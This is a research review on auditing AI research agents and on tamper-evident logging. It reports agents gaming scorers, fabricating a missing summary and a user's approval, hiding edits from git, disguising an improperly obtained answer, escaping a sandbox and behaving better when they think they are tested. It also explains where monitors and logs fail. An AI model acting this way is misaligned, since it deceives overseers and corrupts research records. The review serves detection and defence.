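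Every leading model tested gamed its tasks in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the comparison of models before and after training to reason will probably stay relevant for longer than the ranking. In four pairs of open models, the version with this training gamed its tasks between 32 and 170 per cent more often, so a rate of 10 per cent of runs would rise to between 13 and 27 per cent. The average rise was 301 per cent in the coding settings, which is about four times the earlier rate, and 43 per cent in the others. This is a bad sign for research agents, because they spend most of their time writing code.

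One setting is very close to research fraud. The agent has to complete several tasks and save the answers, but the file describing one task is empty. In the standard version, that file should have contained an article to summarise. The agent can open the scoring program, which checks only that every answer exists and has roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened it, saw that the check was loose, and invented a summary of the missing article. It did not edit the scoring program, which ran as written and passed the answer. The transcript is the evidence of fabrication, because it shows that the agent found the file empty.

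An auditor could detect other exploits only by comparing many transcripts. In a customer service setting, for example, the agent is supposed to end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. The agent could get better ratings by leaving the link out when a customer is angry. A single missing link wouldn't prove that this had happened, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how much more often a model omitted the link with a hostile customer than with a friendly one.

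Clear instructions helped more here than with o3. Telling a model not to use the specific exploit lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. However, such an instruction can cover only exploits that someone has foreseen. When the prompt for the missing-article setting told the models to skip any task they could not solve, the rate there fell to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for the rest.

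### Detecting a changed scorer automatically

METR depended on people and a language model to recognise cheating. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested conventional software that checks whether an agent has changed the evaluation code or read test data during training. The agents had to improve programs for three machine-learning tasks (predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging whether a sentence was positive). Each run started in a fresh folder containing the training program, the evaluation code and the data.

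The software collects three kinds of evidence:

- It calculates a hash of the evaluation code before and after the run. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly produces a different hash.
- It logs each file that the programs open, which program opened it, and whether the file belongs to the training or the test data.
- It compares the score that the agent's copy of the evaluation code reports with a trusted score from a separate reference program.

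Suppose the agent's copy of the evaluation code reports an accuracy of 0.94 and the reference program gives 0.81. If the hash has also changed, the software labels the run as evaluator tampering. If neither the hash nor the file log shows anything wrong, it labels the difference inconclusive. This is sensible because the two scores sometimes disagreed even in control runs, where the agent had edited nothing (11 of 240 runs in the unprotected setting). The software never labeled a control run as cheating.

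Under the same rule, an in-memory change like o3's might not be labeled tampering. The evaluator's file, and therefore its hash, would stay the same, so the only sign would be an unexplained difference between two scores. Atinafu and Cohen list manipulation that preserves the hash among the attacks they do not fully cover.

They also tested two protections. One calculates the score with a clean copy of the evaluation code from outside the folder and ignores the agent's copy. The other blocks training programs from opening test data. A scripted attacker tried both kinds of cheating 120 times under each arrangement, with each of two language models.

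| Protection | Attacks on the evaluation code that succeeded | Attempts to use test data that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Clean copy of the evaluation code | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each protection stops only the fault it targets, so trustworthy evaluation code can still produce a worthless score. If an agent trains on the test answers, for example, the code will correctly measure a program that has already seen them.

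Atinafu and Cohen then gave agents an ordinary instruction to improve the score, without suggesting that they cheat. These agents tried to change the evaluation code in half the runs, and never opened test data during training. Every attempt to change the code succeeded when there was no clean copy, and none succeeded when there was one.

The figure of one half combines equal numbers of runs from two agent designs, and it was the same for both language models. This is exactly the result we would see if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. The models were very small and old, with about one billion and seven billion parameters, and may not have understood what they were changing. The study is better evidence that the detection works than of how often a current agent would cheat.

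Using both protections added about 2 per cent to the median running time when the agent edited nothing. With active agents, the setups that used a clean copy took 25 to 31 per cent longer, which Atinafu and Cohen attribute to extra checks and repeated evaluations. That is a lot of extra time for a project that runs for days. A laboratory could probably reduce it by letting the agent use its own scorer while it works and running the trusted scorer only on results the laboratory plans to report.

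The file log runs inside the same process as the experiment, so it can miss a file that the agent opens through another program. Without the clean copy, the reference program is also in the agent's folder, so an agent could make the two scores agree by changing both scorers in the same way.

### Edits kept out of the code history

None of these agents altered the record of their edits. Anthropic reported an exception in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. An earlier version of the model found a way to edit files it did not have permission to change, then took further steps to keep those changes out of the git history.

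An auditor who relied on the Git history would have seen nothing unusual, and the final result of the task might have looked normal too. Git is a good record of changes that an agent has no reason to hide, but an agent with enough control over a folder also has some control over the history stored there.

The same card describes a model that accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method its instructions prohibited. It did not report this. It tried to solve the problem independently, and reasoned that it should make sure its final answer wasn't too accurate. METR's search for abnormally high scores would miss an agent that successfully disguised its score this way, but this model's attempt was visible in its reasoning.

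An agent can also put a false statement into the output of its own commands. An earlier version of Mythos Preview, told to take only read-only actions, wrote a command that would have posted a comment on the code-sharing site GitHub while printing a message that this was a dry run and nothing was really being posted. The harness blocked the command, and the model wrote that it had been an accident. If the command had run, the transcript would have shown the command that produced the false message, which is a strong reason to keep commands as well as their output.

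Anthropic reports that earlier versions of Mythos Preview covered up rule violations in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. Its automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming agent, and no clear case involving the final version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic adds that the rate may be higher where the chance to hide something is more obvious. The figures also count only detected cover-ups, so they would be too low if a model had misled the monitoring.

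Rare behaviour is hard to find by testing. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 interactions, a test of 10,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of including a case. Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours before giving its staff full access, but it found the most worrying behaviour only later, by monitoring records of their ordinary work with the model.

Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity during these episodes and found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. Most people who audit an agent's research can't do this because they have only the text.

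### What later system cards report

Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, has more detail on how agents get round controls. It reports that monitoring found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, and found no long-term strategic evasion of oversight.

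Some of these cases involved false records. In one, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before Fable 5.1 could delete something, and the model made up a quotation in which the user gave permission. Anyone who read only the approval would have thought the deletion was authorised. The transcript contained the user's actual messages, so comparing them with the quotation could expose the fabrication.

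Anthropic also measured how often training rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks by obtaining answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. This happened in about 0.06 per cent of Mythos 5.1's runs, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 per cent for earlier Claude models. But in new tests where Mythos 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, it showed behaviour resembling reward hacking about 15 per cent of the time. The opportunities a task offers for cheating seem to matter at least as much as the model.

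In one of thousands of trials run by an outside partner, Fable 5.1 also used a flaw in the partner's sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its earlier records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing unnoticed. Because those records still existed, the partner could correct its assessment of a model it had already finished testing.

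Current agents can have low cheating rates and still describe their work inaccurately. When peralice and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 in November, its cheating rate was close to zero in almost all of their test environments. An automated grader had flagged some runs, but the model's own account made these look like false alarms. On closer inspection, the model had given numbers that differed slightly from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solution did. The code was unaltered and available, but a reader who trusted the model's summary would have cleared the model.

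Measured rates may also depend on whether a model thinks it is being tested. In an environment where Fable 5.2 was known to cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line had barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is consistent with Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In that model's automated behavioural tests, 43 per cent of transcripts contained internal signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 (cheema 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). An agent that behaves better under test may cheat more often in real research than its test results suggest, so auditors should check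 the traces of the research itself.

### Edits that need a second record

An auditor can find most of these edits by reading an ordinary trace, if the trace is complete. The auditor needs a second record if the agent can alter the trace, or if the audit must establish the true result as well as the fact that something changed.

| What the agent does | Where the ordinary trace shows it | What a second record would add |
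|---|---|---|
| Extends a limit in its experiment file | Code history and transcript | The harness's time log gives the actual running time |
| Changes a timer | Code history and transcript | An outside clock gives the true time |
| Replaces the scorer in memory | The agent's code and transcript, but not the scorer's file | A clean scorer gives the true score |
| Reads test data | Transcript or file log, unless another program opens the file | A log kept by the operating system can catch reads that the first log misses |
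| Keeps an edit out of git | Transcript | An outside copy of the files shows what changed |
| Invents a user's approval | Transcript | The approval system's own log confirms what the user authorised |

The second record must be stored where the agent cannot edit it. Ordinary file permissions may not be enough, since the early version of Mythos Preview got past them before hiding its edits. A copy in the same folder, or even on the same machine, is therefore a weak safeguard against a capable agent.

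Even a reliable second record won't always explain a discrepancy. If The AI Scientist had succeeded in extending its time limit, an outside clock could have shown that an experiment ran for more than two hours. But an auditor would still need the prompt, the original file and the edit to decide whether the agent had broken a rule, and outsiders don't have those records for that run.

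## What can a trace leave out or get wrong, and what prevents it?

A second record is little help if the agent can edit it too. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four popular agents that run on a user's own computer. In all four, the software that decides which files the agent may open has the same privileges as the software that processes incoming messages. Some agents of this kind can also rewrite their own code, and could rewrite a log they can access.

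The basic remedy is to have a separate process write the log under an account that the agent cannot use. The harness sends each event to this process but cannot open its files. The process saves the events in append-only storage, which allows new entries but not changes or deletions. This stops an ordinary agent from altering the log, but it may not stop whoever administers the storage, and an outside auditor could not tell whether an administrator had changed something.

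### Linking the entries

A hash, the short code that Atinafu and Cohen used to detect changes to a file, can also link the entries of a log in a hash chain:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || m_i)

In this formula, m_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. Each hash covers one entry and the hash before it, so it depends on every entry up to that point.

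The hash function SHA-256 produces 256-bit values, but a toy version with three digits shows the pattern. It starts from 0. For each entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last three digits. Suppose an agent logs accuracies of 71, 74, 68, 75 and 73 per cent from five runs, then changes the third to 78.

| Entry | Original accuracy | Original hash | Accuracy after the edit | Hash after the edit |
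|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 071 | 71 | 071 |
| 2 | 74 | 571 | 74 | 571 |
| 3 | 68 | 065 | 78 | 075 |
| 4 | 75 | 530 | 75 | 600 |
| 5 | 73 | 783 | 73 | 273 |

The edit changes the third hash and every later one. If the agent leaves the old hashes in place, an auditor who recalculates them will notice the mismatch. With the toy function, also changing entry 4 to 5 would bring the chain back to 530. Nobody knows a practical way to find an entry that does this for SHA-256.

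But the agent could edit entry 3 and replace hashes 3 to 5 with new ones. The new chain would be consistent, so nobody who has only the log could tell that it replaced another. Someone therefore has to store the last hash elsewhere. If a journal or a timestamping service already holds 783, a chain that ends in 273 is not the original.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log of agents' permissions with a hash chain of this kind. Operators can copy the latest hash to locked storage or a public log. Without such a copy, an administrator could rewrite the whole log undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator also runs the append-only log where the copy is kept.

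### Proving that one entry belongs

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is inefficient because the auditor needs every later entry to recompute the last hash. A Merkle tree avoids this. With eight entries, the logger hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four values, then two, then one, called the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the log's owner supplies three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and compares the final value with the root.

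A proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes because 8 is 2^3, and a proof for 1,048,576 entries, or 2^20, needs only 20. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, while a list of every entry's hash would take more than 33 million. The auditor doesn't have to see the other entries, which may contain patient data or unpublished work. But the proof shows only that this one entry is in the tree, and the owner may have left other entries out of it.

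### Protecting entries from before a break-in

The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined forward integrity in 1997. A log has this property if an intruder who takes over the logging machine cannot change earlier entries without detection. The logger attaches a code to each entry, calculated with a secret key. It then derives the next key from the current one with a function that nobody can reverse, and erases the old key:

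K_(i+1) = F(K_i)

An auditor who keeps the first key somewhere safe can derive all the others and check every code. If an agent takes control of the logger at entry 600, it finds K_600 and can forge that entry and everything after it. To change entry 599 it would need K_599, which no longer exists on the machine. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) described a method that takes little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading the old entries.

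Forward integrity protects only the log entries written before the logger was compromised, so it offers no protection if the agent controlled the logger from the first entry.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a working system for AI agents that combines several of these methods. For every action, the system saves what the model proposed, which rules and people approved it, what actually ran and what changed. It also saves hashes of the sources and code the agent used, and the identity of any other agent that delegated the task.

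The recorder links these events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree from every hundred. It then combines the tree's root, M_t, with the value from the previous batch:

R_t = H(M_t || R_(t−1))

It posts R_t to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. If someone removes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with logs of 10,000 events at ten positions and measured how often each layer of protection detected it.

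| Change to the log | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With a public copy too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two conflicting versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last event because, in this design, each event's hash is stored in the next event, and no event follows the last. An operator could also keep two logs with the same beginning and show each to a different auditor. Both would be internally valid, so only the public copy can expose the second. The perfect scores are unsurprising because they follow from the mathematics if the program works correctly.

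The full system uses little time and storage, with a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in the same test, so the full system adds only about half of those amounts, although Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the full amounts as additions. The longest trace that Siow and colleagues examined had 2,816 tool calls. Recording it would take about a second, most of it spent signing the 28 batches. These figures come mainly from simulated work, with only 38 events from real agents.

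Posting 100,000 events to a blockchain in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, an intruder could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log, because those events would not have been posted yet. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

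Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only where the parties haven't agreed on someone to trust. A university and a journal could probably agree on an archive or a timestamping service, so most research wouldn't need a blockchain.

### False entries with valid hashes

A tamper-evident log shows whether anyone has changed an entry since the logger sealed it, but not whether the entry was true when written. If Stapel had typed his invented answers into such a log, it would have preserved them unchanged.

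A hash chain can pass verification even when the program writing the record falsifies it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to Aider, a harness for programming agents, and making Aider falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs Aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times. Digital signatures have the same weakness. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a system for sealing agents' records, acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it.

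Records can also be wrong without dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested another, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls the model had made. These records looked complete, and Dai and colleagues discovered the gaps only because they had a second record.

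That second record came from a ledger outside the harness. The ledger logged every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. The team compared the two records, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission from the harness's record and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or alteration. The comparison caught all 28 falsified runs.

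In a stricter test, the team fixed the comparison rules before the runs and found 64 of 66 alterations. On the 84 unaltered records, the comparison flagged only tool calls that SWE-agent had really left out. Reading the harness's record without the ledger worked much less well. On a different set of records, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 49 per cent of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, caught 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent.

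The ledger is not yet ready to use with just any harness. On an earlier set of 115 unaltered records, the rules written in advance produced 37 false alarms, mostly because a run's final output never goes back to the model and so never entered the part of the ledger that records what does. Further exemptions reduced the false alarms to one, but the team wrote some of them after seeing the records. The tasks also lasted seven minutes at most, far less than a typical research project.

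An operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it too. In this study, the company that ran the model had its own copy of every call, and all 708 matched the ledger exactly.

Few agents have anything similar. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of 11 commercial and open-source tracing tools in June 2026, and none offered a way to detect whether a record had been altered.

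### What happens inside a command

A transcript may contain one line that starts a training program and nothing about what the program does for the next ten hours. The program could open the test answers, download a trained model or launch other programs, and the harness would record only what the training program printed.

The operating system can record much of this. Its core, the kernel, handles every request to open a file or start a program, so a monitor there can record these requests without relying on the agent's software to report them. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a monitor that observes both an agent's network traffic and its requests to the kernel.

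*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tracking data through files. Its monitor marks the agent's process, then passes the mark to any program it starts, any file those programs write and any program that later reads such a file. In the paper's test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. Langfuse, which records what an application reports about itself, could not follow the data past the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 repetitions. In a separate stress test, it slowed the computer by 0.2 to 3.5 per cent.

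An auditor could use the same idea in reverse, by marking the test answers and checking whether the mark reaches the training program. A mark would justify a closer look but would not prove that the agent had cheated, because Agent-Warden marks a parent program whenever a marked child finishes, even if the parent never used the child's output. Agent-Warden also misses files that a program maps directly into its memory, a common way to load large data sets in machine learning. It also depends on the agent not having taken control of the kernel.

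File records don't show what the program calculated, so the auditor also needs the exact code that ran. The latest version in git may not be enough, because an agent can run a file with uncommitted changes. The software used in *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model designs that researchers and AI agents carried out together, keeps a fuller record. For each run, it saves the code version, whether the working files differed from it, the complete settings, and hashes of the data and software environment.

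With these, someone can repeat the run in a clean environment and score it with trusted evaluation code, which defeated every attack on the scorer in Atinafu and Cohen's tests. The result may still differ by chance. In *LoopTitan*, three training runs that differed only in random seed scored 0.9995, 0.9971 and 0.9959 bits per byte (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). When comparing designs with one run each, the team treats any difference below 0.0037 as noise. If an agent reported 0.9959 and an auditor got 0.9995 with a new seed, the difference of 0.0036 would not be grounds for an accusation.

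Repeating a run also costs about as much as the first run. A cheaper check is to recalculate the paper's numbers from saved results. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) leaves a script that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling a language model. This protects well against misattribution, but a script that starts from saved results will repeat any falsehood in them.

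### Runs that nobody submitted

A trace can be complete and accurate for one session while leaving out every other session. An agent, or the person using it, could run an experiment twenty times and submit only the trace of the best attempt. If a method has no real effect and each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Epoch AI could discover this kind of selection in InnovationEval because the traces it held included the runs.

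Agents make such searches easy. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people test changes to a product by comparing two versions. In some sessions, it recommended ways to get a positive result, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The team now audits completed sessions for such recommendations.

Each individual analysis may be defensible. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents different personas and had them answer the same questions from the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs. On an immigration data set that 42 human teams had analysed, the agents reproduced 72 per cent of the gap between the estimates of teams with different ideologies. Miao and colleagues conclude that the main problem is often selection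 among defensible analyses. An auditor who saw only the chosen analysis might find nothing wrong with it.

As one remedy, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI scientists register each hypothesis before any simulation or automated laboratory test. Registration would need only one extra request in their software, so skipping it would be hard to excuse as an oversight.

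*LoopTitan* shows how registration can work for individual runs. The software creates a record before a run receives any processors, and nobody can change its settings afterwards. The released collection covers 12 studies and 482 runs over 36 days, including 31 runs that failed or were stopped. A checking program compares each run's record with the study's plan and ignores what the agents report about the run.

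Registering a prediction doesn't prevent lucky results. *LoopTitan* predicted that one change to a model would reduce its error by more than 0.002 bits per byte. The first seed gave a reduction of 0.004, so the prediction held as registered. Over three seeds the average reduction was 0.0014, which was within the noise.

It also doesn't prevent an agent from trying something in private and registering it only after it works. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof that the agent's own log can't rule this out. Suppose the log lists runs A and B. It would look the same if the agent had also done run C and left it out, so no check of the log alone can establish that it is complete. However, a single independent record of run C would be enough to show that the log is incomplete.

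Computing records can provide that evidence. In one *LoopTitan* study, eight runs used 315 hours of processor time, or about 39 hours each. If the computing centre's own meter had shown 394 hours, the equivalent of two more runs would have been unaccounted for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) discusses the same check for whole data centres, where the declared work has to add up to total capacity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) detected hidden training from the electric current a processor drew, but the method failed silently when the reference recordings were corrupt.

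Extra processor time doesn't identify who used it or why. Similarly, in an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm's signed log lists three emails from an agent, while the mail server shows four from the same account, and a person may have sent the fourth. Small experiments are harder still to count because they can run on a private laptop, where no computing centre records usage. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* did all its local computing on one laptop.

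### Data from a laboratory

A trace usually starts when data reach the agent. If someone gives the agent a false file, the trace will accurately record every step of an analysis based on false data.

Dai and colleagues created this situation with software that changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's log. The false result then entered the ledger of messages too. But the operating system had recorded the test program's exit code, which indicated a failure. This exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because the record came directly from the test program.

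A record of Schön's experiments would have needed to begin at the measuring instrument. Suppose an agent had drawn his figures from data files he supplied. Its trace would have linked each curve to a file and, if the agent had copied or scaled the data, shown the command. But Schön could have multiplied a curve by 3.96 before handing over the file. The trace would then have led to two apparently original data files, and the committee would still have had to rely on their identical noise to detect the duplication.

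To close this gap, the instrument would have to record each voltage and current as it measured them, together with the time, temperature and settings. It would add the readings to a hash chain and send the latest hash outside the laboratory before Schön could open the file. Each curve in the polythiophene figure would then need its own series of readings, with its own times and random errors, which a copied curve would lack. The committee could also have seen that the smooth part of the curve in the carbon-60 paper didn't match the readings.

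The laboratory's other equipment could provide a second record. If a file contained measurements near absolute zero from a night when the cooling system's log showed room temperature, at least one of them would be wrong.

Even a genuine reading shows only that the instrument measured something. A researcher could connect a known superconductor and label it polythiophene. The laboratory would also have to record how it made each sample, keep the sample, and let someone else measure it again. The committee that investigated Schön lacked devices and witnesses too, so better data files would have solved only part of the problem.

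Log entries about what people said or did can also be wrong. In another invented case from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation for an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for it. If an agent reports that a technician checked a sample, the confirmation should likewise come from the technician's own account, though that wouldn't show how carefully the technician had looked. An online survey could have recorded when each answer arrived in Stapel's studies, but he could have filled in the forms himself.

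### The model's stated reasons

The reasoning that a model writes down may not match what drove its actions, as Anthropic's look inside an early Mythos Preview suggested. Readers can also give an agent's words too much weight. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 what had happened in the 14 runs with an invented sentence, it quoted that sentence as the agent's own report every time. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder, partly because it varies between models and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. That seems too strict for research, since written reasoning can expose an attempt to mislead, as it did in one of Anthropic's cases. It is better to keep the reasoning, check it against the agent's actions and, where possible, repeat the task with one condition changed. Luo and colleagues did this by reversing the test scores, and the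 systems chose different experiments. Such a test can show what influences an agent across many runs, but not why it made a particular choice in one of them.

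## Can agent traces go missing as raw data did?

An auditor can check an agent's trace only if somebody has kept it. Schön deleted his files, reportedly to free space on an old computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deletes its transcripts after 30 days unless the user changes a setting.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves each transcript as plain text on the user's computer, including the contents of files it reads and the output of its commands, and deletes it after 30 days by default. The user can shorten this period to one day, stop the program from writing transcripts, or delete everything for a project with a single command. The user can also extend the period, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that setting it to 99,999 days delays deletion for 274 years.

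Automatic deletion doesn't touch the project folder, so the agent's code, git history and saved results normally survive. It removes the transcript, including the agent's remarks about its choices, like those that showed agents in InnovationEval knew they were picking the best run. Some results may also be lost, because in many sessions Claude Code has a temporary folder for helper scripts and intermediate results, which it deletes along with the transcript. The operating system may clear that folder sooner, for instance when the computer restarts.

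Research can take longer than the 30 days that transcripts are kept by default. The runs in *LoopTitan* took place over 36 days, so on that setting, transcripts of sessions that ended in the first few days would have disappeared before the last run.

Other tools and services have different rules. The table combines the periods in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, OpenAI's developer documentation and OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*. (Codex is OpenAI's programming agent, and an API is the service through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.)

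| Record | Who holds it | Default period | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcript | User | 30 days | User or employer |
| Transcript of a session in Claude's desktop app | User | No limit | User or employer |
| Copy of a local session for an organisation's compliance staff | Anthropic | 6 years | Organisation |
| Session of an agent that Anthropic hosts | Anthropic | Until deleted | Customer |
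| Codex chat, for users signed in to ChatGPT | OpenAI | Until deleted | User |
| API requests to Claude Fable 5.2 and similar models | Anthropic | 30 days | Anthropic |
| API requests in OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | OpenAI, or customers it approves for zero retention |

Two researchers could therefore do the same work with Claude Code and leave very different records. One whose employer has the compliance service might leave a copy that lasts six years and is outside the researcher's control, while one with a personal account might leave nothing after a month. Universities that use ChatGPT Edu are also better placed to preserve records, because their administrators decide how long OpenAI keeps the content.

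The providers make exceptions. Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems have flagged it, and both companies keep records for longer when the law requires it. But an investigator can't count on either exception, and OpenAI cannot recover a Codex chat after a user deletes it.

### The reasoning that customers never receive

Even customers who save everything do not get the model's full written reasoning. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw text. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but the newest models return an empty field by default. OpenAI's API doesn't return the reasoning text either.

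Reasoning can contain evidence that appears nowhere else. An early Claude model considered how to keep an improperly obtained answer from looking too accurate, and Anthropic could read that reasoning. An outside auditor would have seen a summary at best, and the summary might have left that part out.

Both companies send customers an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the customer's software returns so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic's servers can decrypt the copies it sends. In principle, a laboratory could save these copies and ask the provider to decrypt them during an investigation, if the provider still had the keys and agreed to help. Neither company's documentation offers this service.

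### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or grade students, be able to record events automatically in logs. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

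None of this applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products.

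Even then, the duties probably won't apply to most research agents. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general tool such as Claude Code would not qualify, but ordinary research programming isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Where the duties do apply, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, which need not involve saving the output of every experiment.

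The United States has a much longer retention period for research funded by the Public Health Service, but it begins later. Under 42 CFR 93.318, reproduced in the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Research Records* (2025), an institution must keep the record of a misconduct proceeding, and all the evidence it secured, for seven years after the proceeding ends.

Suppose an agent finishes an experiment on 1 March, a journal publishes the paper in September and a reader complains in October. By default, Claude Code would have deleted the transcript around the end of March, and the provider's 30-day copy would have expired at about the same time. The university would have to keep any evidence it found for seven years, but the transcript would already be gone. This delay is only seven months, whereas the committees that investigated Stapel examined papers more than ten years old.

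The federal definition of a research record doesn't mention agent transcripts, but its list of examples is open-ended. The Office of Research Integrity wants the evidence to include whatever the researcher used to generate data, document results and draw conclusions, which would cover a transcript. Whenever possible, the institution must secure the records before or when it tells the researcher about the allegation.

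If the research used an agent, the institution would also have to immediately copy the transcripts or turn off automatic deletion. Otherwise the system would keep deleting them during the inquiry, even if the researcher did nothing. Under the current US rule on missing records, the loss of transcripts that expired before the researcher learned of the allegations would not count as evidence against anyone.

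### What journals and conferences ask for

Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has recommended that journals require authors to disclose their use of AI. Readers of such a disclosure learn that an agent helped with the analysis, but they get nothing they can check.

Computer science conferences ask for more technical detail, but not for traces. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, reviewed the existing measures in May and found that no major conference had a way for outsiders to verify that a paper's numbers came from an actual program run. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors fill in a checklist about their methods, but an author who invented the results could tick the same boxes.

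Some conferences award badges to papers after volunteers have tested their code. The test is optional, and most venues hold it after accepting the paper. It shows only that the code runs, so an author could submit working code and report numbers that the code didn't produce.

These badges may not even have increased the supply of working code. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four leading security conferences. About 40 per cent came with code or other materials, and 44 per cent of those materials ran, so about 18 per cent of the papers had something that worked. Introducing committees to test the materials made no statistically significant difference. Luo and colleagues have called for conferences and journals to require the submission of logs and code, and the poor results of voluntary sharing are a good argument for that.

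### What developers release

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what the developers of 24 automated research systems had made public.

| Material | Systems that released it |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 of 24 (38%) |

At least one of the nine, ResearchAgent, released seeds but no traces, so at most eight released traces. One person coded all 24 systems. A second person agreed with the coding of released materials in nine cases out of ten, but worked only from abstracts. Ding and colleagues did not test whether any of the released code still ran.

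A system can also count as having released traces without releasing the ones an auditor needs. Sakana's first AI Scientist is among the nine, but its released logs don't include the two "blooper" runs.

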